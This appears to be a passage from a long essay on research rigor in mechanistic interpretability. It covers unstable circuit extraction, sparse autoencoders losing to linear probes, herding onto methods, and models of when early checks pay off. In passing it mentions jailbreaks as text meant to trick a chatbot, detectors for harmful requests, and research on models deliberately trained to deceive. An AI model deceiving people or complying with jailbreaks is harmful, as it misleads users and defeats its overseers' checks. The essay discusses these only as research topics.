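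People noticed the problem early. The show notes for *episode 995 candidate genes*, from the podcast Science Fictions, list a failed replication in 2005, a meta-analysis that found nothing in 2009 and a critical review in 2011. Yet researchers kept publishing on these genes, some of them after 2019. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, a later study in Pakistan, found no association and still recommended studying the same six genes in more detail.

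Border's team wrote that the genes were defensible targets given what researchers knew in the 1990s and early 2000s. The original guess was easy to make and worth testing, and most of the wasted effort came from the many studies that relied on it before anyone had tested it with enough people.

### Circuits that change with the data

Interpretability researchers now often use an algorithm to find circuits. They give it pairs of inputs, such as a sentence and a corrupted version that no longer has the same answer. For each connection between parts of the model, the algorithm estimates how much the output would change if the connection's value were replaced with its value on the corrupted input. It then keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects. Measuring every effect exactly takes many runs of the model, so most researchers use a faster approximation based on gradients.

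If later work is to build on such a circuit, another researcher should get roughly the same one from similar data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on three language models and three simple tasks. They resampled each dataset 100 times, drawing examples at random with repeats allowed, and reran the whole procedure each time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared connections.

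The average overlap score was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average score of 0.80. Circuits varied more in Llama models with about a billion weights than in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, which suggests that the problem may get worse in the models people most want to understand.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the importance of a typical connection varied from one input to the next by about half its average. The approximation increased this variation, often to more than the average.

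The researcher's settings mattered even more. On a task where the model reads a year and has to predict a later one, two reasonable groups of settings gave different circuits for the same Llama model. One circuit had 28 connections and the other had 10, and they shared only three. Each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so their accuracy would not have helped anyone choose between them.

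Méloux and colleagues do not claim that the models lack stable mechanisms. Some of the instability may come from small samples and noisy approximations, which better methods could reduce. They distinguish this from the problem that several explanations can fit equally well even with unlimited data. Some of their circuits were also poor explanations, and poor explanations can be expected to vary. On another task in the same Llama model, every circuit disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of the inputs.

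Some researchers suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, though they describe this threshold as tentative. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that equivalent examples of the same concept can yield substantially different circuits, and proposes a method meant to guarantee stability.

### Circuits that change with the analyst

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, considered a company that had to rely on such a circuit to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same statement if they studied the same model with the same software but chose different settings.

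The test used GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model must work out who receives the book. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and took every option from published software, including several ways of scoring connections, corrupting inputs and judging circuits. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the work was spread.

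Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of the combinations, was that the behaviour came from early layers, and the next most common, from 28 per cent, was that it came from late layers. If one of these were right, an engineer who relied on the other would look for the mechanism in the wrong part of the model.

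Much of the disagreement was about circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the rate of disagreement fell to 27 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The algorithms therefore do better than chance, but an analyst could hardly rely on their results to identify where the behaviour comes from.

The 73 per cent figure probably exaggerates how often two real analysts would disagree, because Mahale counted every combination equally and most analysts would choose popular settings. But if two analysts agreed only because both kept the software's defaults, they would be like the forty groups with one script. The study also covers only one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model.

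One of the software's seven documented ways of scoring connections crashed every time on this task. A fault like this is harmless because nobody can publish a result from a program that doesn't run. The bug that went unnoticed in brain-imaging software for 15 years did more damage because the program still produced plausible maps.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

The variation may be harmless. If a model has many interchangeable connections, an algorithm may keep different sets of them on different runs, and each set may do the same job.

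Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which a model reads a string of unrelated words, then sees the first five again and has to predict the word that followed them. They made versions with rarer and more common words, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

The circuits for rare and common words differed, and in the four larger models the rare-word circuits were consistently larger. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found only for one group of words and added them to a core common to all the circuits, accuracy improved nearly as much on the other groups as on that one. Without this test, a researcher could easily have concluded that the models copy rare words by a special mechanism. Three circuits found for the same group of words in the largest model shared only 21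 to 27 per cent of their connections, yet each worked about as well on the data used to find the others.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, and confirmed in six of them that the two rules relied on different parts. The tests found the difference in those six.

So the variation does little to weaken a claim that a circuit can do the task, but it seriously weakens a claim that a particular connection is essential, or that the model has two mechanisms because an algorithm found two circuits. In the four larger models, more than half of a circuit's connections were missing from at least one other circuit that worked equally well. A student may spend three months explaining one of those connections when it is there only because of how the circuit was extracted.

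Mahale made the same kind of comparison but found that the circuits tended to get different examples right, with almost no more agreement than their accuracy alone would produce. The results may differ because the two studies compared different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one method and varied the words, and nearly all their circuits kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method too, and a third of the usable circuits had only 10 connections. Some circuits may therefore be interchangeable and others not, and a researcher can't tell which she has without testing each circuit on the other's data.

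*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also identifies a flaw in a shared method. If a circuit includes the connection from component A to component B, a strict test keeps only that connection. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most studies use a looser test, which lets A send its output everywhere once any of its connections is in the circuit. In the largest model, the looser test raised the measured accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points. Papers that used it may all report accurate circuits partly because the test is lenient.

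### When later experiments catch the error

Defenders of early looseness can reply that errors correct themselves. If a result is false, experiments that rely on it will fail, and the researchers will go back and find out why. This is sometimes true, and we can say roughly when. Suppose each project built on a false result has a chance $d$ of exposing it. Researchers will then start on average $1/d$ projects before one exposes it, and the total waste is

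$$W = \frac{F \times c}{d}$$

In the earlier example, if every project exposes the error it builds on, the errors last about half a year and waste 30 months of work. If one project in four does, they last two years and waste 120 months. The total waste doesn't depend on the number of projects per year, because when more people build on a false result, they waste work faster but also expose the error sooner.

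So the reply depends on $d$, which is high when the next experiment would visibly fail if the result were false. A colleague who reads about the volcano unit might switch it on while the model writes about a bakery. If the model starts writing encyclopaedia entries instead of mentioning lava, he knows within minutes that something is wrong. Nanda's advice to falsify quickly works well here because feedback is fast and the new experiment tests the claim in a different way.

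If the colleague instead reads the unit's top passages in the same encyclopaedia, $d$ is close to zero. He and the next ten people to check will find volcanoes again. Belief in *Bathybius* lasted seven years partly because Haeckel's supporting evidence probably came from mud kept in spirits, as Huxley's had.

A failed experiment also has to count against the claim it tested. When the early findings on 5-HTTLPR did not replicate, some researchers concluded that the gene mattered only under stress, and others that different variants of the same genes were responsible. Both ideas were reasonable, and each allowed the research to continue for years. Similarly, a researcher who extracts a different circuit from new data might doubt the first one, but she can also conclude that the model has a second mechanism. The copying study shows how convincing that explanation would look.

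*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opens with two conflicting studies, a disagreement that was resolved fairly quickly. In 2025, a year after the second study, a third found that both had been partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare directly. Anyone who read the first two papers could see the contradiction. Readers have no such contradiction to notice when only one group has studied a circuit, or when every group has used the same lenient test.

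Shared tools can also spread checks for errors. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding circuits, includes a test that extracts each circuit again from three resampled datasets and reports the average overlap. Three is far fewer than the 100 that Méloux and colleagues recommend, but the test can still alert researchers to a problem they might not have thought to look for.

For chains, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a system that records which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each claim depends on. It argues that the field benefited from starting out informally but now has enough experience to begin setting standards. With such a record, someone who discovered that the volcano unit responds to encyclopaedia prose could quickly find the colleague's circuit, the student's explanation and the engineer's edit, and tell all three people what to redo.

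## How researchers herd onto one method

An error can waste the time of people who never build on it, by drawing them to the method that produced it. Researchers **herd** when they adopt a method more than the evidence warrants because others use it. A method can also be popular for good reason, as when fifty groups each test it on their own problem and find that it beats what they had before. But if two groups tested it and forty-eight joined because of those two, its popularity adds no evidence beyond the first two groups' tests.

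### How unchecked results draw a crowd

Early successes often look stronger than they are. Suppose a new way of finding volcano units is no better than the old one, but quick comparisons are noisy enough to favour the new one a fifth of the time. If twenty groups try it, about four will see a win and publish, while the other sixteen assume they made a setup mistake and move on. A student who reads the literature then finds four papers in favour and none against. If each group had used a larger test and a stronger baseline, so that false wins occurred only one time in fifty, probably none of them would have published.

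Shared tools then make it easy to join. By 2024, a newcomer to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could download already trained SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma models. On the website Neuronpedia, she could type in a sentence and see which latents responded. Choosing the method with the best tools is sensible, but her choice is very weak evidence of whether the method works.

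People may still count a method's popularity as evidence that it works. Suppose a student starts out undecided, sees forty groups using a method, and treats each as an independent judge who is right 60 per cent of the time. Each group multiplies her odds that the method works by 1.5, so forty of them bring the odds to about eleven million to one. If thirty-eight of the groups copied the first two, the odds should be only 2.25 to one, a probability of about 69 per cent.

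Claude Shannon saw something like this happen to information theory, which he founded in 1948. In *The Bandwagon* (1956), he wrote that it had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". Biologists, psychologists, linguists and economists were applying it, and he thought the publicity had attracted some of them. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in these fields, but only after slow experimental work. For example, only experiments could show whether a person sometimes acts like an ideal decoder. He feared that the theory's popularity would collapse overnight once people realised that a few exciting words did not solve all their problems, so he asked his colleagues to raise their critical standards and to publish only their best work, after careful criticism.

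Information theory was a very good theory, so researchers can herd onto a method that deserves a good deal of use.

### A model of settling too soon

Philosophers have built models of how communication affects what a scientific community ends up believing. Kevin Zollman (2025) calls this field network epistemology, the study of how the structure of a social network influences which beliefs people acquire, pass on and abandon. His best-known result, from *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), is that in some contexts a community is more reliable when its members know less about one another's experiments.

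*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with a group of clinicians. They all know that an old drug works half the time. A new drug works slightly more often, with probability $0.5 + \epsilon$, but the clinicians know only that its success rate is either $0.5 + \epsilon$ or $0.5 - \epsilon$. Each starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better and prescribes whichever drug she favours to $n$ patients. She then uses Bayes' rule to update her belief on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with, and chooses again.

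If $k$ of the $n$ patients on the new drug recover, the odds that it is better change by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.5+\epsilon}{0.5-\epsilon}\right)^{2k-n}$$

Zollman set $\epsilon$ at 0.001, so the new drug cures one more patient in a thousand than the old one. If a clinician gives the new drug to 1,000 patients and only 480 recover, the odds that it is the better drug are multiplied by about 0.85. A clinician who was 53 per cent sure of the new drug is now 49 per cent sure and goes back to the old one. Even though the new drug is better, chance produces a batch this bad or worse about one time in ten.

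The damage from an unlucky batch of results depends on who hears about it. If all the clinicians share their results with each other, one such batch can push many clinicians' confidence in the new drug below 50 per cent at once. Once they have all gone back to prescribing the old drug, nobody collects more data on the new one, so they never find out that they were wrong. If the clinicians form a ring and each hears only from her two neighbours, some will probably keep prescribing the new drug, and their results can later win the others back. Zollman found that groups with more connections agreed sooner but were less likely to settle on the better drug. In later work he found that clinicians with strong initial opinions could also help, because they kept both drugs in use for longer.

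Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model with a much wider range of settings, using at least 10,000 simulations for each. They varied the new drug's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of patients per round from 1 to 6,000, and the number of clinicians from 4 to 100. The ring did better only in a small part of this range, where there were few clinicians, each treating few patients per round, and the two drugs were nearly equally effective. When the drugs differed a little more, bad luck seldom hid the difference, and the ring only slowed everyone down. They conclude that such models suggest possibilities worth investigating in real communities. In *Question Difficulty, Epistemic Success, and Convergence*, Grim, Singer and colleagues likewise found that the effect of a network's structure depends on the kind of question its members are trying to answer.

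Interpretability has some of the features that make Zollman's effect possible, including a small field and many small tests. But the model differs from the field in a way that matters for SAEs. A clinician can see whether her patients recover, so her data are noisy but accurate, and with enough of them she will get the right answer. An interpretability researcher often sees only a score. If a useless method scores nearly as high, collecting more scores won't show her which method is better. Sharing less or running larger batches wouldn't help either.

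The model's clinicians also make their lasting mistake by abandoning the new drug, whereas interpretability researchers crowded onto the new method. People in the model who adopt the uncertain option keep learning about it, which suggests that a herd will eventually discover its own method's faults but may never discover the merits of the methods it neglected.

### The enthusiasm of 2023

Two groups published SAEs for language models within weeks of each other. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked with two small Pythia models. Training one of their SAEs took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer model in much greater detail. They found latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences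 and Hebrew, and published them all in a browsable interface. Anthropic presented the work as a path to breaking complex networks into parts people can understand.

Both groups ran baselines. Cunningham and colleagues used a language model to score how interpretable each latent was, then compared the scores with those of four other sets of directions in the same model: its own neurons or coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The SAE latents scored much higher in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. In the fourth layer they only matched independent component analysis, and in the final layer they scored hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues reported this plainly and suggested that SAEs might work less well in later layers, or that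 the scoring method might not capture what later latents do.

Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons. Jermyn, a co-author, scored both without knowing which was which, on a scale that rewarded specific and consistent explanations. He judged examples of weak activity as well as the strongest ones. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. In a separate test, a language model used each description to pick out the words that a latent or neuron made more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

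As a control, they also shuffled the entries within each of their model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for these. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the text alone could supply.

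This was a good control, and they drew a reasonable conclusion from it for a one-layer model. They warned that their results were less likely to carry over to deeper models, but cited Cunningham and colleagues, who had found interpretable features in models with several layers, as corroboration that their features were "not just telling us about the data distribution". Cunningham and colleagues' interpretability scores could not support that conclusion, because all four baselines used the same trained model. The ablations in the same paper gave better support. For example, removing a latent for apostrophes made the model less likely to predict the "s" that often follows one.

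Neither group's comparisons showed whether an SAE would detect a concept better than an ordinary probe. That mattered less to people who hoped SAEs would eventually provide a complete list of a model's features. Cunningham and colleagues called this an "ambitious dream", because such a list might let people guarantee that a model would never deceive anyone. Over the next year, researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and openly available models, and proposed new designs such as JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

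### Against an ordinary probe

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs, and in March 2025 it published the results of testing them on a practical task. Sharkey called this paper the final straw for the second wave. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect users asking a chatbot for something harmful. They trained their detectors on harmful and harmless requests, including some with jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying), and tested them on new datasets with different jailbreaks. They made the task harder by including harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous question.

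They expected SAEs to do well on the new data. A probe reads every number in the activations, so it may pick up accidental differences between the two sets of examples. A detector that uses only a few latents, each standing for a real concept, should be less easily misled.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single latent could not even fit the training examples. One that used about twenty latents fitted them and did well on similar requests, but it was distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues then trained the SAEs further on chat conversations, which closed only about half the gap. They also found that a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations did worse than one trained on the activations themselves, so the SAE was probably losing information that the task needed.

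Smith and colleagues said they would set aside fundamental SAE research for the time being. They doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability, though they did not call them useless, and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them. Their reasons included that other groups had obtained poor results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and that there had been few clear successes.

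One of those groups was Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who presented *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested SAEs on 113 classification problems, under conditions that ought to have favoured them, such as very few examples, mislabelled examples, or test data unlike the training data. For each problem, they tried several ordinary methods and kept the one that did best on held-out examples. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the options and found no consistent improvement.

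Kantamneni and colleagues said they had really wanted SAEs to win, but their several promising results did not hold up when they looked harder for baselines. SAE probes that could use every token in a passage beat the standard baselines 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent, but those baselines read only the last token. Against a baseline that could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. In another test, SAE latents helped them find a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI's passages more often ended with a full stop. They could find the same flaw by properly examining an ordinary classifier.

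### What the good scores had hidden

Tests by Korznikov and colleagues in 2026 help explain how SAEs could score well for so long. They created 3,200 artificial features in a space of only 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs exactly the right number of latents and the right level of sparsity. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. Yet three of the designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent.

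Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. The distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used implies that the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features, and many of the things safety researchers want to find are rare.

Feature frequency was only part of the problem. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, but the similar BatchTopK design found only 3 out of 3,200. BatchTopK nevertheless explained about two thirds of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on active latents left it less room to reconstruct the data in some other way.

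The made-up features were independent of one another and a real model's are not, so real models may be harder or easier than this test. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### What an earlier check would have changed

Researchers did run checks in 2023, and the SAEs passed most of them. The randomised-network control worked on a one-layer model, but Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs trained on random transformers can get interpretability scores surprisingly similar to those of SAEs trained on real ones. Researchers had also tested SAEs on made-up data with known features, but according to Korznikov and colleagues these tests typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs in practice have 32 or more latents per dimension. The field had therefore checked SAEs on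 small cases, then moved on to large ones without repeating the checks.

The missing check was a comparison with linear probes, which researchers had used for years and could have tried against an SAE in 2023. In the online discussion where Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, answered the DeepMind team, another commenter said his group had compared several simple ways of finding directions in a model that year. The group did not include SAEs, which others in the same training programme were only just starting to develop. They found that linear probes were very good at classification, and that an even simpler method, subtracting the average activations of one class from those of another, worked well for both classifying and steering. They published this as one figure in a long paper.

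If somebody had made the comparison in 2023, the SAE would very likely have lost. It's less clear that this would have justified giving up on SAEs. The early ones were crude, and defenders could have argued that a better design would close the gap. Smith and colleagues similarly say of their own results that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

The comparison with a linear probe would have been more useful if researchers had repeated it for every new design. The designs of 2024 reconstructed activations better than their predecessors at a given level of sparsity, so a reader of the papers introducing them would have seen steady progress. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that any improvement between designs on their probing problems was marginal and not statistically significant. A researcher who had been tracking the gap with a linear probe would have noticed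 this within a design or two, and could then have worked on why latents miss or distort concepts, as Smith and colleagues now recommend.

The check would have done less to restrain people who wanted SAEs for other purposes. A poor result at detecting one concept would not have worried someone hoping for a complete list of a model's features very much. The important test for her was the one on synthetic data with realistic proportions, which didn't require a large language model.

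### In defence of the crowd

Most of the people who exposed the weaknesses of SAEs had helped to build them. Rajamanoharan had led the work on two popular designs before he co-led the DeepMind study. He and Nanda also co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Sharkey, who co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, later helped to show that SAEs do not find a model's basic units. About eighteen months passed between the first papers and DeepMind's announcement, whereas geneticists kept publishing on the supposed depression gene for more than two decades.

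Korznikov and colleagues could do this partly because the many researchers working on SAEs had built good tools. They trained their SAEs with an open-source library, at about twelve hours each on one graphics processor, and scored them with SAEBench, a public set of tests. If only two or three groups had worked on SAEs, each with its own private code, it might have taken much longer to find out that the scores did not distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. This defence of herding also has some theoretical support. Zollman (2010) modelled people who tend to conform to those around them, and found that conformity makes a group more reliable in some contexts.

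Marks also disputed what the probing results showed. He thought that even a perfect SAE, with every concept in its own latent and nothing missing, might not beat an ordinary probe on new data, because a probe can use everything in the activations and is trained on labelled examples of what it should detect. So the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few sensible concepts, which is interesting but not the main reason to build an SAE.

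The better reason is that an SAE needs no labels. A researcher has to think of a concept, such as harmful requests, before training a probe for it, but an SAE may turn up a concept nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues had a small success of this kind when they used SAEs to quickly discover that the harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket. They corrected this before the final comparison, which helped the linear probes because they might otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

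This defence is plausible, but baselines have weakened it somewhat too. Marks and colleagues had used SAE latents to remove gender bias from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive, though he still thought interpretability could help in harder cases where nobody can collect the right labels. One of the DeepMind researchers agreed that SAEs might be useful for generating hypotheses, and compared them to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that need not be the true ones. But he was unsure whether SAEs generate hypotheses better than methods that need no access to a model's internals.

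Researchers can also herd onto one measure. For two years, designers of SAEs competed to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which was precise, easy to compute and widely accepted. Smith and colleagues urged the field to do much less of this. They also criticised the usual way of averaging interpretability scores, because an SAE can score well even if a few uninterpretable latents are active most of the time. Olah and Jermyn had already warned about metrics of this kind. If researchers now judge every method by how well it detects harmful requests, they will repeat the mistake with a better metric, because a probe can detect those requests perfectly and still reveal little about how the model works.

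Disappointment can spread the same way enthusiasm does. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary published two months after DeepMind's announcement, cites the SAE result among several failures and concludes that society should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Its author recommends representation engineering, a rival approach that he had worked on himself. He is right that new findings in the field have often caused short-lived excitement, but one method's loss to a linear probe on one task is no evidence about parameter decomposition, for example, which was not in the comparison.

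### SAE research in 2026

Researchers kept using SAEs after 2025 but claimed less for them. DeepMind's team kept them as one tool among several and moved on to other projects, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Even Marks, who defended SAEs, described them as a tool for "fancy clustering" that loosely links the clusters to a model's mechanisms. He granted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model needed to change their views substantially.

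New work continued to appear in 2026. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (January 2026) uses a model's weights to address a question that many people in 2023 would have considered half settled. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (April 2026) proposes another change to the training method. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released a larger set of synthetic tests, in which the features are correlated as they would be in a real model.

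Korznikov and colleagues propose their partly random SAEs as a routine baseline for new designs, in a paper accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Beating this baseline by a wide margin would be stronger evidence that a design had learned real features. In their experiments, fully trained SAEs did not beat it by a wide margin.

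## What early checks cost and what they save

A researcher who spends a day on a control has one less day for new ideas, so she may make fewer discoveries. Whether the control is worth the time depends on how many of her ideas are wrong, how well her tests tell right ideas from wrong ones, and how much damage a false finding does. The worked example below shows how these quantities trade off, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured them for interpretability.

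### Sixty days of ideas

Suppose the volcano researcher has 60 working days and a long list of ideas of the form "this unit represents that topic", and one idea in ten is right. Her quick test is to read the passages that activate a unit most and zero the unit on a few of them. It takes a day and passes 80 per cent of right ideas and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Her careful test adds a random network, a word-count baseline and fifty other units for comparison. It takes five days and passes 95 per cent of right ideas and 2 per cent of wrong ones.

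She gets through only 12 ideas if she gives each one the careful test, and 60 if she uses the quick test alone. She can also give every idea the quick test and then give the careful test only to those that pass. Out of 100 ideas, 8 right ones and 18 wrong ones pass the quick test, so the average idea takes $1 + 0.26 \times 5 = 2.3$ days, and she gets through about 26 ideas.

| Plan | Ideas tested | Right findings | False findings | Share of findings that are right |
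|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful test only | 12 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 84% |
| Quick test only | 60 | 4.8 | 10.8 | 31% |
| Quick, then careful | 26 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 95% |

The two-step plan beats the careful test alone on both counts, so she has no reason to test every idea carefully. The choice between the two-step plan and the quick test alone depends on how much a false finding costs. Let $c$ be that cost as a fraction of what a right finding is worth. The two plans are equally good when

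$$4.8 - 10.8c = 1.98 - 0.09c$$

which gives $c \approx 0.26$. If a false finding costs less than about a quarter of what a right one is worth, she should skip the careful test. If it costs more than 0.44, the quick test alone does net harm, and the field would be better off if she took the 60 days as a holiday.

If people start two three-month projects a year on a false finding and it lasts half a year, it wastes three researcher-months, by the earlier estimate. The quick test alone is then better only if a right finding is worth more than about 11 researcher-months. If the error lasts two years, a right finding has to be worth more than about 46.

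The model favors the quick test in one respect, because it counts her 4.8 right findings in full even though nobody can tell which of her 15.6 findings are right. A colleague who wants to use them has to do the careful test himself or risk relying on wrong ones.

### What moves the threshold

The general formula for the break-even cost is

$$c^* = \frac{\pi a}{(1-\pi)\,b} \times \frac{1 - A/(1+ks)}{1 - B/(1+ks)}$$

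Here $\pi$ is the share of ideas that are right, $a$ and $b$ are the shares of right and wrong ideas that pass the quick test, and $A$ and $B$ are the same shares for the careful test. The careful test takes $k$ times as long as the quick one, and a share $s$ of all ideas reaches it. The first fraction is the odds that an idea is right once it has passed the quick test, 0.44 in the example. The two-step plan can only lower the threshold from that value, and it lowers it more when the careful test is fast and accurate.

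Olah and Jermyn worry that a careful test may rely on a bad measure. Suppose her test does, and it passes only 40 per cent of right ideas. The two-step plan then yields only 0.8 right findings, and the threshold rises to 0.37. If the test also passes 40 per cent of wrong ideas, the threshold reaches 0.44, because the test throws out right and wrong ideas at the same rate. So a bad measure strengthens the case for skipping the careful test, but it can't justify publishing quick findings that cost more than 0.44 each.

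The calculation also assumes that the two tests err independently, so that a wrong idea that passes the quick test is no more likely than any other to pass the careful one. This is often untrue. If she took all her passages from an encyclopaedia, a unit that responds to encyclopaedia prose may pass both tests. If half of the wrong ideas that pass the quick test also pass the careful one, the two-step plan produces 2.3 false findings and 2.0 right ones, and the threshold rises to 0.33. She would do better to spend some of the five days on passages from a different source than all of them on larger samples from the same one.

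The share of ideas that are right matters most. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, reach a similar conclusion about science in general. They argue that the base rate of true effects is the main influence on how often published results replicate, and that low replication rates are to be expected in fields such as the search for effective drugs, where true effects are rare. In our example, the threshold changes with the base rate as follows:

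| Share of ideas that are right | Break-even cost of a false finding |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.26 |
| 30% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.9 |

A researcher who has good reasons for each idea can therefore use quite loose checks, but one who screens a hundred thousand latents for anything interesting can't. If nobody yet knows which hypotheses to consider, as some defenders of loose checks argue, then most of the field's ideas are probably wrong and it can tolerate little looseness. That uncertainty is a better reason to try many ideas than to publish the ones that pass a quick test.

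### Replicating before or after publication

The researcher in this model decides alone, but in a real field other people can do the careful test later. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2020) simulated a community of psychologists to find out who should repeat experiments and when. The simulated scientists were honest and competent. Each round began with 100 studies, and 9 per cent of all possible studies could discover a true effect. In the main simulations, a study reported an effect 80 per cent of the time when one existed and 5 per cent of the time when none did.

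Lewandowsky and Oberauer compared private and public replication. Under private replication, each scientist repeats every significant result and publishes it only if it holds up. Under public replication, scientists publish every significant result, and the community repeats only those it finds interesting. They based their model of interest on citations in psychology, where nearly 40 per cent of articles receive five or fewer citations within three years. In the model, the community was likely to replicate a finding if its citations would have put it in the top tenth.

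The community discovered about the same number of true and interesting effects with private replication as with public replication, but private replication required around ten more studies, or about 10 per cent of the total effort. Of the 100 initial studies, about seven find a true effect and between four and five report a false one. Private replication repeats all twelve or so, while public replication repeats only the few that people care about. When a perfect theory guided the choice of experiments, private replication took nearly 40 per cent more effort, because more of the first studies succeeded and every success led to another experiment.

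Lewandowsky and Oberauer conclude that publishing findings that may not replicate can be efficient if the community manages it properly. This is probably the best formal support for tolerating early sloppiness, and it also holds for low statistical power and for Bayesian tests. But they count experiments, not the work people waste by building on a finding before anyone has repeated it. In their simulation, the community promptly repeats interesting findings. Geneticists found the supposed depression gene extremely interesting, but they built on it for years before anyone tested it with enough people.

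The simulation also relies on the two experiments having independent errors, so a false effect passes both only 0.25 per cent of the time ($0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$). Two interpretability groups that use the same flawed dataset or the same lenient test of a circuit will both accept a false effect far more often than that.

Lewandowsky and Oberauer also found that citations do not predict which findings replicate. So a community that waits to see which findings become popular can use popularity to decide which ones are worth checking, but not as a sign that they are true.

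Replication may not be the right goal. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2019) distinguish reproducible results from other things we want from science, such as discovering the truth early, keeping hold of it once found, and spending much of our time on it. Science seems to progress despite irreproducible results, so they built a mathematical model to study how these goals relate. A false result can be reproducible if everyone tests the volcano unit on the same encyclopaedia passages, and a true result can be hard to reproduce if a real feature appears with only some SAE seeds.

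Sikorski and Andreoletti (2023), in *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences*, defend the traditional view that replications always contribute to knowledge. Repeating an experiment can teach us about the original one and about the limits of the effect. This is compatible with Lewandowsky and Oberauer's result, because a replication can be informative and still be a poor use of a researcher's time. The volcano researcher would learn something by rerunning her careful test on a unit nobody will use, but she would learn more by running it on one that three colleagues are about to build on.

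### What real checks cost

The example assumes a careful test takes five days, but most checks in interpretability take much more computer time than human time. A researcher can build the word-count baseline in an afternoon with hardly any computing. Training an SAE with a second seed takes more computing, but only a few minutes of her attention, because she changes one number and leaves the program running overnight. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about twelve hours each on one graphics processor, so a second seed takes another twelve.

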